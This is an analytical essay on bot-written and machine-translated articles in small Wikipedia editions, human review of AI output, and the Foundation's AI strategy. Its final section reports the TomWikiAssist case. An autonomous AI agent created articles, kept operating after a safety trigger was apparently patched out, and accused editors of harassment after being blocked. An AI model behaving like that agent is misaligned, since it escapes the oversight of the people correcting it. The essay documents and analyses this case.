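The case for publishing generated text is most sympathetic in smaller language editions of Wikipedia, where some readers may otherwise have no article on a subject. Many of these editions have almost nobody to write an article or check a generated one. On the English Wikipedia, by contrast, a volunteer might write the article instead, and someone can usually check a generated draft.

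### The size of the gap

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026. The table compares the English edition with seven others, all in languages with more than ten million speakers. An active account is a registered account that has done something on the site in the previous 30 days.

| Edition | Articles | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 252,465 |
| Bengali | 194,000 | 1,748 |
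| Swahili | 140,000 | 220 |
| Hausa | 122,000 | 273 |
| Yoruba | 41,000 | 69 |
| Amharic | 16,000 | 71 |
| Zulu | 13,000 | 43 |
| Oromo | 2,000 | 27 |

English has about 3,700 articles for every one in Oromo. This ratio is only a rough measure of what readers are missing, because articles vary in length and quality, but no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

The number of speakers does little to explain it. Catalan has roughly ten million speakers, and its edition has 810,000 articles and 2,398 active accounts. That is more active accounts than Bengali has, with over 200 million speakers. Internet access, spare time and schooling in the language probably matter more. These things can change, but slowly, and supporters of generated text do not want readers to wait. Their argument runs as follows:

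1. Many readers lack articles in their own language.
2. Volunteers are too few to write them.
3. An imperfect article is better than none.
4. So machines should write the missing articles.

The table is strong evidence that volunteers are scarce, but that scarcity also means few people can correct machine-written text. The rest of the argument depends on whether readers want the articles that machines can supply and how flawed those articles are. Several editions have been testing this for more than a decade.

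### Editions that bots built

Sverker Johansson, a Swedish editor, developed Lsjbot, the bot that had written about 454,000 Swedish articles by 2013. It fills templates from databases and does not use an LLM. Johansson also ran it on the Wikipedias in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines. He chose Cebuano because his wife is a native speaker, though he is not fluent in it. The Cebuano edition had about 30,000 articles when the bot started in December 2012. It reached one million in July 2014 and five million in August 2017, and it is now the second-largest Wikipedia.

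Bots wrote much of several other editions too. Reeves and Simperl report that more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions are automatically generated, and that a single user generated over a million articles in Egyptian Arabic.

| Edition | Articles | Active accounts | Articles per active account |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 252,465 | 29 |
| Vietnamese | 1,307,000 | 4,031 | 320 |
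| Swedish | 2,632,000 | 4,643 | 570 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 462,000 | 281 | 1,600 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,634,000 | 319 | 5,100 |
| Waray | 1,267,000 | 64 | 20,000 |
| Cebuano | 6,116,000 | 203 | 30,000 |

If every active account on the Cebuano edition reviewed ten articles every day, reviewing every article once would take more than eight years.

Few Filipinos seem to read the Cebuano Wikipedia. In March 2021, 90% of Wikipedia page views from the Philippines went to the English edition and 5% to Tagalog. Only about 11% of the Cebuano edition's views came from the Philippines, roughly the same as from France, while 30% came from China and 22% from the United States. Since few people in China read Cebuano, much of that traffic was probably automated.

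One explanation is that educated Filipinos prefer to read about most subjects in English, even when Cebuano articles exist. Another is that the bot wrote about the wrong subjects. In July 2015, when the edition had 1.21 million articles, 95.8% of them were about living things and 3.3% were about towns and other settlements. All other subjects, including history, medicine, law, art and biography, made up the remaining 1% or so. Earlier bots had added about ten thousand articles on French municipalities. Databases of species and municipalities are easier to find than databases of Cebuano literature.

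Egypt allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In September 2018, the Egyptian Arabic edition received 2% of Wikipedia page views in the country. It had just over 20,000 articles in August 2019 and passed one million in July 2020. In December 2022 it had 2 million views from Egypt, or about 3%, against 43 million for the standard Arabic edition and 18 million for the English one. The number of articles had grown fiftyfold, but the edition's share of views had risen by at most one percentage point. The two shares may have been counted differently, and some Egyptians object on principle to an encyclopaedia in dialect. Even so, if a shortage of articles had been the main reason readers stayed away, a million new ones should have made more difference.

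Supporters of article bots also hope that stubs will attract editors, since adding a sentence to a page is easier than starting one. The Cebuano figures give little support to this. In 2020 Vice reported that Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of the edition's 29.5 million edits, and that no human was among its ten most active editors. The Cebuano edition has fewer active accounts than the Tagalog edition, which has 248, even though it has 120 times as many articles as Tagalog's 51,000. The comparison is imperfect, because Tagalog is the basis of the Philippines' national language and has other advantages. The Vietnamese edition has both a large share of bot articles and a working community, though nothing suggests that the bots created that community.

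Editors found grammatical or factual errors in many of the Cebuano pages, and there were too few people to correct them. Reeves and Simperl say the quality of the Egyptian Arabic articles is disputed. Researchers compared template-written articles in the Egyptian and Moroccan editions with their counterparts in standard Arabic and English, and found that the template-written ones had little prose, few or no citations, and repetitive structures. An article without citations fails the verifiability policy as the English edition applies it, even if the database behind the article is accurate.

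Johansson has defended the bot by saying that human articles are "mainly written by young, white, male nerds and reflect male interests". That is a fair criticism of volunteer writing, and a bot that covers every species in a list does treat them all alike. However, adding an article on each known beetle does not correct the shortage of articles about women.

The communities have reached different conclusions. Lsjbot no longer creates articles in Swedish, where Johansson says "opinions shifted", or in Waray, where editors could not agree about it. By January 2019 it had produced some 9.5 million articles, about a third of them in Swedish. The Swedish edition now has fewer articles in total than Lsjbot had written for it, so its editors have apparently deleted many. In Cebuano, a 2018 proposal to delete everything and start again won little support. The difference may be due as much to the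 number of editors available to delete articles as to their opinions, because the Swedish edition has more than 20 times as many active accounts.

### When an imperfect article is better than none

An imperfect article can be thin, wrong, or badly written in the reader's language. A correct two-sentence article about a beetle does little harm, though somebody has to update it if zoologists reclassify the species. A wrong dose in an article about malaria could do a great deal of harm. Sentences that no native speaker would write can mislead people learning the language, even if every fact is right.

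The value of a generated article also depends on what readers would do without it. Someone who also reads English or Danish would probably open the article in that language, so a stub that stops them from looking further leaves them worse off. Someone who reads only Oromo may have no such alternative, and a plain, accurate article on malaria could be very valuable to them. The claim that an imperfect article is better than none is therefore most convincing for important subjects and for people who read only one language. However, the bots mostly wrote about obscure subjects, and in places where many readers know a second language.

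### Translating articles that people wrote

Translation can cover a wider range of subjects than text generated from databases, because a translator can choose any article in another edition. The Wikimedia Foundation has offered a tool called Content Translation since 2015. It shows the original article beside the new one and, for many languages, fills in each paragraph with machine translation for the user to correct. It carries over links and footnotes and can warn users who have changed too little of the machine's text.

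The Foundation has reported that editors delete articles made with Content Translation less often than other new articles. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the translations are accurate. Articles are often deleted because they are advertisements or their subjects are unsuitable, and both problems are less likely in an article that already exists in another edition. Where only a few dozen people are active, a bad translation may also survive because nobody who could recognise it has opened the page, so a low deletion rate is weaker evidence of quality in Oromo than in French.

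The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and has built its work around LLMs. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, argues that translating a well-sourced article can often achieve more than writing a new one, because the sourcing and structure already exist and the gaps are known. In three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles.

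Editors of the English Wikipedia then found errors in some of these translations, 404 Media reported. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu, of WikiProject AI Cleanup, found that the page "doesn't talk about the La Bourdonnaye family at all". Other translations had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. The article on the 1879 French Senate election included new paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Lebleu had checked the first few translations on a list instead of looking for bad ones, so the errors were probably not rare, but there is no count to calculate a rate from.

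Some of these faults could come from the French originals, since human-written articles contain unsupported claims too. Added paragraphs are new faults, because a translator has no reason to add anything. An editor has to compare the translation with the original to tell an inherited fault from a new one.

OKA's working conditions may explain why translators missed the errors. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour, and expected 5 to 20 articles a week depending on their size. In a 40-hour week, that allows between two and eight hours per article. At six minutes per claim, a translator with two hours could check only half of an article with 40 claims and would have no time left to translate it. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota. He said some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time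 spent, which he attributed to individual enthusiasm.

The English edition's editors decided to restrict OKA's translators rather than ban OKA. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if they add more such content. Other editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann said he would prefer the same standards for everyone, but accepted that people often hold organised, funded projects to a higher standard.

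OKA has since told translators to run each finished draft through a second LLM to check it against the original for omissions and discrepancies. Zimmermann describes this as an addition to human review. It is a sensible use of an LLM because the model has both complete texts to compare. The check should catch invented paragraphs, but it cannot catch a claim that was already unsupported in the French original.

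### Competence in both languages

The English Wikipedia now has a separate guideline for LLM-assisted translation. An editor may publish an LLM's translation of an article from another edition only if they know both languages well enough to confirm that it is accurate. Before publishing, they must remove all invented material and any breaches of the core content policies, check the original article's sources, make sure that the translation reflects them fairly, and give an inline citation for each claim that someone is likely to challenge. They must also credit the original article's authors. Editors may put raw output in their personal pages or the draft space only if they label it as needing review by somebody skilled in both languages. They should assume that any online translator contains an LLM unless they have confirmed otherwise.

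The condition about sources conflicts with Zimmermann's argument that the sourcing is already done. A translator who has to open the sources again doesn't have to find them or plan the article, but still has to do the checking. The editors' position is reasonable given how much unsupported text Wikipedia already contains, but a community that badly needs articles might decide that an accurate translation of an imperfect article is good enough.

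The guideline covers only translations into English. Most of the evidence from OKA also concerns large languages, for which translation software works well and bilingual editors are easy to find. In a small edition, the requirement to know both languages is harder to meet and more important. Many speakers of small languages are bilingual, but only a few of them edit Wikipedia, so strictly enforcing the requirement would leave some editions almost empty.

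### How errors can feed on themselves

Mistakes in a small edition can also damage the tools that people use to translate into that language. The process has four steps:

1. Someone who doesn't speak the language publishes a machine translation with errors in it.
2. No fluent editor notices, so the errors stay.
3. A company collects text in that language to train a new model. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections available online.
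4. The new model learns some of the errors as normal usage, and the next contributor publishes them again.

In large languages, the sheer amount of human writing dilutes the errors. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model trained on clean text gets a share *b* of its sentences wrong. Suppose also that a share *s* of the training text is uncorrected output from earlier models, and that the new model picks up the errors in it in proportion. Over several generations, the error rate *e* settles where

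> e = b + s × e, so e = b / (1 − s)

As an illustration, if *b* is 10%, the error rate settles at 10.5% when 5% of the training text is machine output, at 20% when 50% is, and at 50% when 80% is. Developers can filter out suspect text, and a model can learn part of a language's grammar from related languages. But filtering requires someone who can tell good text from bad, and a company may have no employees who speak the language.

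Template bots create a milder version of the problem. Their grammar may be correct, but the Cebuano edition repeats the same few sentences about animals a million times, so a model trained on it would learn little about how people write. Developers can at least identify most of these articles because the bots edited under their own accounts, but they can't identify translations that people pasted in this way.

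The Greenlandic edition is the best-known example of one damaged by machine translation. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation, says that people who did not speak the language had filled much of the edition with machine translations. The pages contained faulty grammar, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to save the edition, found that many of the pages would pass for Greenlandic only with people who couldn't read the language.

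The official reasons for closing the edition went beyond machine text. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a forum post, reproduces the comment with which a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted the proposal on 12 September 2025. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. The edition had hardly grown for five years, and people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude towards it. The committee member added that machine text "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". Some of it came from experimental Greenlandic translation tools, and more recent text from tools such as Google Translate. The one active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete it.

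The Greenlandic edition had never had a viable community, so AI did not destroy a thriving encyclopaedia, and some of the bad text came from older translation programs. An edition that nobody edits is normally just small and out of date, but machine translation meant that this one was publishing false Greenlandic under Wikipedia's name. The committee moved to close it partly because of the risk of harm to the language, and provided for any remaining content to go to the Incubator, a site for editions that are not yet ready.

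The comment documents the first two steps of the feedback process, in which bad text appears and no fluent speakers are there to remove it. It does not trace any error into a later model, and nobody seems to have published such a trace for Greenlandic. The later steps are likely, given how developers collect text, but the size of their effect is unknown.

Small editions have more reason than the English one to ban translations that no fluent speaker has read. Such a rule would have kept most of the nonsense out of the Greenlandic edition. It would also have left that edition nearly empty, but the edition closed even without the rule.

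### Abstract Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation is developing another way to fill the gap, which does not depend on an LLM's command of a small language. In Abstract Wikipedia, people record what an article should state in a form that belongs to no language, and programs then turn it into sentences in each one. Denny Vrandečić, a co-founder of the database Wikidata, suggested a forerunner in 2013, and the Foundation's board approved the project in July 2020. In simplified form, it would handle the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany" like this:

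1. A contributor selects a pattern, "X is the Y of Z", and fills it with entries from Wikidata. Berlin is Q64 there and Germany is Q183, whatever people call them in their own languages.
2. For each language, volunteers write a function, a small program that turns this pattern into a sentence. They keep the functions in Wikifunctions, a public library that opened in July 2023.
3. For a German reader, the function finds the words "Berlin", "Hauptstadt" and "Deutschland". It adds "die" because "Hauptstadt" is feminine, and gives "Deutschland" the ending that means "of". The result is "Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands."
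4. For a Swahili reader, another function produces "Berlin ni mji mkuu wa Ujerumani." The word for "of" is "wa" here because it has to agree with "mji", meaning "city". After "lugha", meaning "language", it would be "ya".

The same functions can also state that Paris is the capital of France. If Germany moved its capital, a contributor would change one entry, and the sentence would change in every language. A person chooses each statement and software only puts it into words, so the result is closer to a translated human article than to a chatbot's draft. A fault in a function would affect many articles, but the errors would follow a pattern, as with Rambot's templates, and one speaker of the language could fix them everywhere by repairing the function.

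Generated text could save a lot of work in a language with few editors. If 500 patterns were enough for a basic encyclopaedia, a few speakers could write the 500 functions needed in a year or two, while 100,000 translations would take them a lifetime.

The project is still in development in late 2026, more than six years after its approval. It has its own web address, and Wikifunctions is running, but the project does not yet supply missing articles in small languages in significant numbers. Four Google Fellows who had worked on it found it at "substantial risk of failure" in an evaluation that The Signpost reported in January 2023. They blamed the technical plan, which required volunteers to build a general library of functions and a system for generating language at the same time. They recommended separating the two, using the programming language Lua, which Wikipedia's editors already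 use, and building on existing open-source software for generating sentences.

The Foundation's staff rejected the advice, arguing that the two parts were inseparable. They also argued that existing systems such as Grammatical Framework could not support some languages, including those in the Niger–Congo B family, such as Swahili and Zulu. If that is right, the easier route would have worked best for the languages that need it least. Still, the slow progress since then supports the Fellows' warning about the plan, even if their alternative would also have had faults.

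Writing the functions takes a fluent speaker who understands both grammar and programming. The Oromo edition has 27 active accounts, and there is no reason to expect many such people among them. Outside volunteers could help with the programming, but only a speaker can tell whether the output sounds right.

This method can also produce only a limited range of sentences. The pattern "X is the Y of Z" works for capitals, populations and dates of birth. A sentence such as "historians disagree about whether the reforms caused the famine or merely failed to prevent it" would need a far more complex pattern that few other sentences would use. Articles made this way could be accurate and up to date but still resemble the bot-written stubs that few people read in Cebuano.

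Shared content would also take some decisions away from individual editions. At present, Bengali editors decide how the Bengali article describes a border dispute. If they used a shared article instead, they would have to argue the point with contributors from everywhere, probably in English. An edition could avoid this by writing its own articles on sensitive subjects, if it had people to write them.

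Progress in LLMs has weakened the case for the project in languages that models already write well. The case remains in languages where training text is scarce, because functions that speakers have written and tested do not require a large body of text. For Greenlandic, 50 reliable sentence patterns might be more useful than a machine translator whose output looks fluent but contains made-up words.

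### Translation on the reader's own device

Readers can already have a browser or phone translate an English article. For a language the software handles well, this has clear advantages over storing a machine translation on Wikipedia. The reader gets the latest version of the English article, no editor has to maintain a second copy, and the reader knows that a machine did the translating. A bad translation also disappears when the reader closes the page, so it cannot end up in the training data for the next model.

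If software translates well into a language, readers can get much the same text without Wikipedia storing an unreviewed translation, but if it translates badly, storing the text fills that language's edition with errors that few people can remove. Evaluations in 2023 found that LLMs could compete with dedicated translation systems for well-resourced pairs of languages but lagged behind for others. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they can translate well into more languages, which makes stored copies less necessary.

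Storing a translation has some advantages. People can find it by searching in their own language, whereas someone who doesn't know the English name of a disease may never reach the English article. Schools can download it and use it offline. Editors can correct it for every later reader. The Foundation could also help people find articles without storing translations, by translating search queries and offering the English article in translation, clearly marked as such. Corrections need a fluent speaker, and a translation that a fluent speaker has read and corrected has been reviewed.

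Translation on demand is therefore a good substitute for raw machine output but a poor one for an article that a competent editor has checked. It also cannot supply what the English edition lacks, so an Oromo reader looking for information on a local poet, court or crop disease may find nothing to translate. If phones can translate the English article on photosynthesis passably, the 27 people active on the Oromo edition could spend their time on those local subjects instead.

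## What it takes for human editors to stay in control

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that people must stay in charge of Wikipedia. Chris Albon and Leila Zia, who lead AI and research at the Wikimedia Foundation, announced its AI strategy in April 2025 in *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*. They wrote that AI cannot replace editors' commitment to reliable knowledge. Smith and colleagues interviewed editors about ORES, a set of machine-learning models that the Foundation built mostly for quality control. According to Reeves and Simperl, these editors would accept such models but wanted people to keep overall control and wanted to understand the models' output.

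This agreement settles little, because "control" can mean anything from researching every sentence to clicking a button.

### What control requires

Human control is the state in which editors decide what the encyclopaedia publishes, have the time and knowledge to judge it, and answer for it. In practice, this takes five things:

1. **Power to refuse.** An editor can reject a text, and it then stays out.
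2. **Competence.** The editor knows the language, and enough about the subject to recognise a bad text.
3. **Time.** The editor has long enough to open the sources.
4. **Knowledge of origin.** The editor knows that software wrote the text, and so which faults to look for.
5. **A person who answers for it.** Other editors can question someone about the text and expect that person to repair any damage. On Wikipedia this can be a username, as long as there is a person behind it who replies.

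Suppose a small edition receives 240 generated articles a day. Its only reviewer, Hana, has two hours each evening, or 30 seconds per article. Most of the footnotes cite sources in a language she can't read, and any article still in the queue after a week is published anyway. She opens each article, sees tidy prose and clicks "approve", so all 240 are logged as approved by a human even though she hasn't checked whether they are accurate.

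A reviewer has control only if they are more likely to reject a bad text than a good one. Hana can reject articles but has no way of knowing which ones deserve it, so a timer that approved an article every 30 seconds would give readers the same encyclopaedia. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has control, since someone who approves 99% of texts may be careless or may be checking the output of an excellent tool.

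*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that Heather Ford's research on editors' concerns about generative AI found a fear that low editor numbers in small Wikipedia editions could "tip the balance away from human control".

Knowing whether a text was generated is the least essential of the five conditions. An editor who checks every source will find unsupported claims no matter who or what wrote them. But few editors check everything, and those who know a text was generated can decide to check more of it.

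### The Descartes trial

The best evidence that editors can control generated text comes from short descriptions, the phrases that tell readers what an article is about in search results and link previews. The short description for Yukon is "Territory of Canada". Many articles lack one. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, trained a language model called Descartes to write these phrases from the text of an article. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week trial of the model.

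Editors who opened the app's tool for short descriptions first saw a screen explaining machine-generated descriptions. They could then tap to reveal two suggestions in random order. If they chose one, the app copied it into the text field, where they could publish it, change it, or delete it and write their own. They could also report a suggestion that seemed to break Wikipedia's policies. Participants needed at least three earlier edits, and only those with at least 50 saw suggestions for biographies of living people.

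The trial offered suggestions to 375 editors on 3,968 articles, and 256 editors published 2,125 machine-generated descriptions. Editors who agreed to detailed logging accepted 23% of suggestions unchanged and 14% with changes. The other 62% count as rejected, including cases where the editor never revealed the suggestions.

Volunteers then graded descriptions in 12 languages from 1 to 5. The machine-generated grades cover only suggestions that an editor had accepted.

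| Language | Accepted suggestions | Human-written | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4.7 | 4.3 | Enable |
| Czech | 4.5 | No grade | Enable |
| Spanish | 4.5 | 4.1 | Enable |
| Italian | 4.2 | 4.4 | Editors with 50+ edits |
| English | 4.0 | 4.5 | Editors with 50+ edits |
| French | 4.0 | 4.1 | Editors with 50+ edits |
| Japanese | 4.0 | 4.5 | Editors with 50+ edits |
| German | 3.9 | 4.1 | Editors with 50+ edits |
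| Hindi | 3.8 | No grade | Editors with 50+ edits |
| Turkish | 3.8 | 3.4 | Enable |
| Arabic | 2.8 | 2.1 | Do not enable |
| Gujarati | 1.0 | No grade | Do not enable |
| All | 4.1 | 4.2 | |

Nine in ten accepted suggestions scored at least 3. The Arabic and Gujarati grades are based on few examples, so they may be weak evidence about the model.

Suggestions accepted by people with under 50 edits averaged 3.6, while those accepted by people with more averaged 4.4. Šakota and colleagues therefore recommended a threshold of 50 edits for six of the 12 languages. In five of the six, accepted suggestions had scored lower than human descriptions, and in Hindi there was no human grade to compare. The threshold is a crude measure of competence, since anyone can reach it in an afternoon by correcting commas. At the request of the app's developers, the researchers also recommended against showing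 suggestions for biographies of living people, although the trial had raised no particular concern about them.

Editors reverted only 20 of the 2,125 machine-generated descriptions, or just under 1%, but the rate may be low only because few people checked them. Graders said they would revert 2.3% of the accepted suggestions. At that rate, editors would have reverted about 49, more than twice as many as they did. The graders would also have rewritten a quarter of the accepted suggestions.

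Human descriptions did no better on this test. The graders would have reverted 15% of the descriptions that editors wrote without suggestions, and rewritten 26%. The trial doesn't establish that Descartes prevents most bad edits, because the average grades for human and machine descriptions were almost equal, which is hard to reconcile with so large a gap. But it gives no sign that the suggestions made Wikipedia's descriptions worse overall.

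### Why review worked, and whether it would work for articles

The editors in the trial had most of what Hana lacked. They had opened the tool to write a description anyway, so reading two suggestions took them seconds. They could check the suggestions against the article. They knew that software had written the suggestions, and they could ignore them and write their own description in the same field. Whatever they published appeared under their own accounts.

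A whole article changes most of this. Checking 40 claims could take four hours, and the evidence is in books and web pages outside Wikipedia. Even a low error rate per item adds up. Suppose that editors checked every claim in a 40-claim article as well as they checked short descriptions, and so let through a bad one 2.3% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad claim in the article would be:

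> 1 − 0.977⁴⁰ ≈ 0.61

So about three in five articles would contain a bad claim that an editor had approved. These articles might still be better than many existing ones, but they would be far less reliable than one would expect from the trial's 2.3%.

An editor reviewing a long text also has to judge what it leaves out and how much space it gives each side. A short description such as "Territory of Canada" doesn't require these judgments, because it has no room to cover controversies. Short descriptions can still be biased, for example by calling someone a "terrorist" when most sources say "militant", but an editor can see the disputed word at once.

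The trial is therefore good evidence for allowing suggestions of a few words. The evidence could plausibly extend to image captions or a one-sentence update that the tool displays with its source. It provides little support for letting editors approve whole articles in the same way.

### Do reviewers defer to fluent text?

Critics of human review argue that time and competence are not enough, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They did worse on the monitoring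 task than people without the aid.

Those volunteers could check by glancing at another instrument. An editor who doubts a sentence may need to find a book, and so is probably more tempted to trust the text. But Wikipedia's reviewers are not a random sample of volunteers, and many enjoy catching mistakes.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much Wikipedia's editors defer to automated suggestions. The nearest evidence comes from the Descartes trial, in which the suggestions that newer editors accepted were of lower quality than those that experienced editors accepted. Deference could explain this difference, but so could unfamiliarity with Wikipedia's conventions for short descriptions. The two groups also saw different suggestions, since only experienced editors saw those for living people. The high share of rejected suggestions doesn't rule out deference, because nobody knows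 how many of them the editors had read.

Defenders of AI assistance reply that a well-designed interface can make people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that, for example, made people decide for themselves before seeing the computer's advice, or showed it only on request. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when the advice was simply explained, but they still relied on it sometimes. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a site that depends on volunteers, who can leave.

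The Descartes tool already hid its suggestions until an editor asked for them. The Foundation's design guidance, *Machine assistance*, recommends explaining what may be wrong or missing in a system's output when that helps people judge it, and showing its sources where possible. The Signpost (2026) reported in June that researchers have also proposed tags that record AI involvement. These measures help give reviewers the knowledge they need. But a list of sources is much less useful to someone who has no time to open them, and it may make an unsupported sentence look more trustworthy.

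Giving editors small tasks helps more. A tool could show an editor one proposed sentence beside the passage that is supposed to support it, and the editor would decide whether the two agree. These conditions are close to those of the Descartes trial. But checking each sentence removes much of the advantage of generating a whole draft at once, because for a draft of 40 sentences, somebody has to find a supporting passage and make a decision for each one. An editor who approves an article one sentence at a time may also never consider whether it covers the right things.

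To measure how much reviewers defer to generated text, researchers could prepare drafts outside the live encyclopaedia, change ten sentences so that they contradict their sources, and count how many each reviewer catches. Reviewers would know they were being tested, but not which sentences were wrong, so they would probably be more careful than usual. If they still missed half the planted errors, approval by a single reviewer would be a poor safeguard. Repeating the test with different interfaces would show whether better design solves the problem.

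### Control by the community

An individual editor can't refuse text that goes directly to readers. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of Simple Article Summaries, machine-written introductions in plainer language, on the mobile version of Wikipedia. The summaries would have appeared without an editor approving each one.

The Wikimedia Foundation paused its project for AI-generated summaries on Wikipedia after editors objected strongly. One editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The same editor praised Wikipedia's "sober boringness", saw no need to copy Google's AI summaries, and regarded the Foundation's term "machine-generated" as another name for AI.

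In the Descartes trial, individual editors controlled each description. Individual editors had no such control over Simple Article Summaries, but the community stopped the feature. A community has control when it can decide whether a tool runs, set the conditions for its use and switch it off.

Editors can review each article without having control over the program that produces them, and the reverse is also possible. A community that approves a census bot stays in control of articles that nobody reads before publication, as long as it can stop the bot and have the errors repaired. Hana's edition might have a reviewer for every article but no say over how many arrive. Free-form LLM drafts need both kinds of control because their errors don't follow a pattern.

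Community control worked in June 2025, but only because editors protested after the Foundation had announced its plan. Editors of the English edition have often influenced the Foundation in this way. A few dozen editors of a small edition probably could not have done the same. Requiring each edition's agreement before a trial begins would protect them better than letting them complain afterwards.

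Communities can also take part earlier, when developers decide what counts as good output. ORES let editors create training data and commission models. Reeves and Simperl report that a later tool, WikiBench, lets editors assemble the examples used to test AI systems. This influence over the standard matters because a tool that scores well on a developer's test may still produce text that editors don't want.

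### The Foundation's strategy

The strategy that Albon and Zia announced in April 2025 concerns AI for editors. Bjork-James summarises its four priorities:

- helping moderators and patrollers, the volunteers who look for bad edits
- giving editors more time for judgement, discussion and consensus
- giving them more time to add local perspectives
- guiding new editors through their first tasks

The Wikimedia Foundation considered but rejected investing mainly in AI-generated knowledge. Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors* lists the reasons, which include bias, invented facts and the risk of discouraging existing volunteers. The Foundation also decided that helping editors should be more than an incidental use of AI. It feared that editors without better tools would have too much to check, since anyone can now easily produce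 convincing text.

The strategy starts with moderation mainly because, if the Foundation invested heavily in generating content first, "the new content will overwhelm the capacity of the editors to moderate them". The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* notes that, according to the strategy, this balance may shift over time, so the Foundation has not permanently rejected generated articles. Starting with moderation is sensible because a tool that speeds up checking is useful whether or not an edition later accepts generated text.

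The strategy also puts human agency ahead of full automation, according to TechSpot. Yet the Foundation announced Simple Article Summaries less than two months later. This did not strictly contradict the strategy, which was for editors, while the summaries were for readers. But the objections to the summaries suggest that editors do not make this distinction and see text at the top of an article as part of the encyclopaedia, whichever department is responsible for it.

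The Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan for 2026–27 continues the emphasis on moderation. The plan covers the organisation's work in general and does not propose generating articles. In it, the Foundation promises automation for experienced volunteers, such as suggested investigations into suspicious activity, and "structured edits" that break editing on a phone into small guided tasks. It also warns that Wikipedia is not gaining new administrators and other experienced volunteers as fast as it needs to. Without them, the remaining reviewers will be short of time even with good tools.

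Two later developments make that shortage harder to fix. The Signpost reported in June 2026 that Community Tech, a development team that supported editors, had disbanded. By July the Foundation was also worried about losing readers. At Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, it presented a plan to keep Wikipedia from disappearing behind chatbots, which use its articles without always sending readers or contributors back (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*).

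Automated moderation raises the same question of control as generated text. A volunteer who accepts every suggested investigation is in Hana's position, except that the mistakes affect other editors. Research by Clément and Guitton, cited by Reeves and Simperl, suggests that Wikipedia's users react more strongly to bots that police behaviour than to bots that do routine chores.

### Agents that edit by themselves

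An AI agent can choose a subject, research it and save an article without a person approving any step. Kitson reports that in June 2026 Jimmy Wales ruled this out for Wikipedia, telling AFP that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit articles directly. But Wales saw a use for agents that alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An editor would then decide whether the news belonged in an article and write the text.

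Wales has influence as a co-founder and a member of the Foundation's board, but the editors of each edition write its content rules. His reason also depends on how reliable agents are, so a better model could weaken it. A case from three months earlier involved a problem that greater accuracy would not solve.

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on the forecasting site Long Bets that was competent enough to pass a casual review, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who review new articles still recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through a program called OpenClaw. It posted on its user page: "I take responsibility for verifying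 the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account. The English edition adopted its stricter guideline later that month, but editors already had a rule against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what it was for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor tried the string of characters again, but it no longer worked. The agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and editors removed its access to the talk page. It then published blog posts about the affair. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one in which the agent stated that its edits had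 "cited verifiable sources".

Even if that was true, it did not meet the fifth condition. An agent can generate a sentence about taking responsibility, but it loses nothing when editors block it, and they have no reason to expect that it will remember their objections or behave differently under a new account. The operator could remember the objections and act differently. An editor who examined the agent's public code found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts to stop the agent, which suggests that a person could control the agent all along but left it to respond to editors on its own.

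IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later named the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Wikipedia's editors could not have published a name themselves, because the site forbids revealing a user's identity. They also could not tell whether the name the agent gave was real. The bot policy avoids these problems by requiring operators to apply for approval and answer for their bots, which they can do under a username.

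That only works for operators who come forward. In a discussion with more than 140 comments, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others replied that an agent can avoid notice by editing as slowly as a person. One pointed out that editors would have to respond in the same way whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a human pretending to be one.

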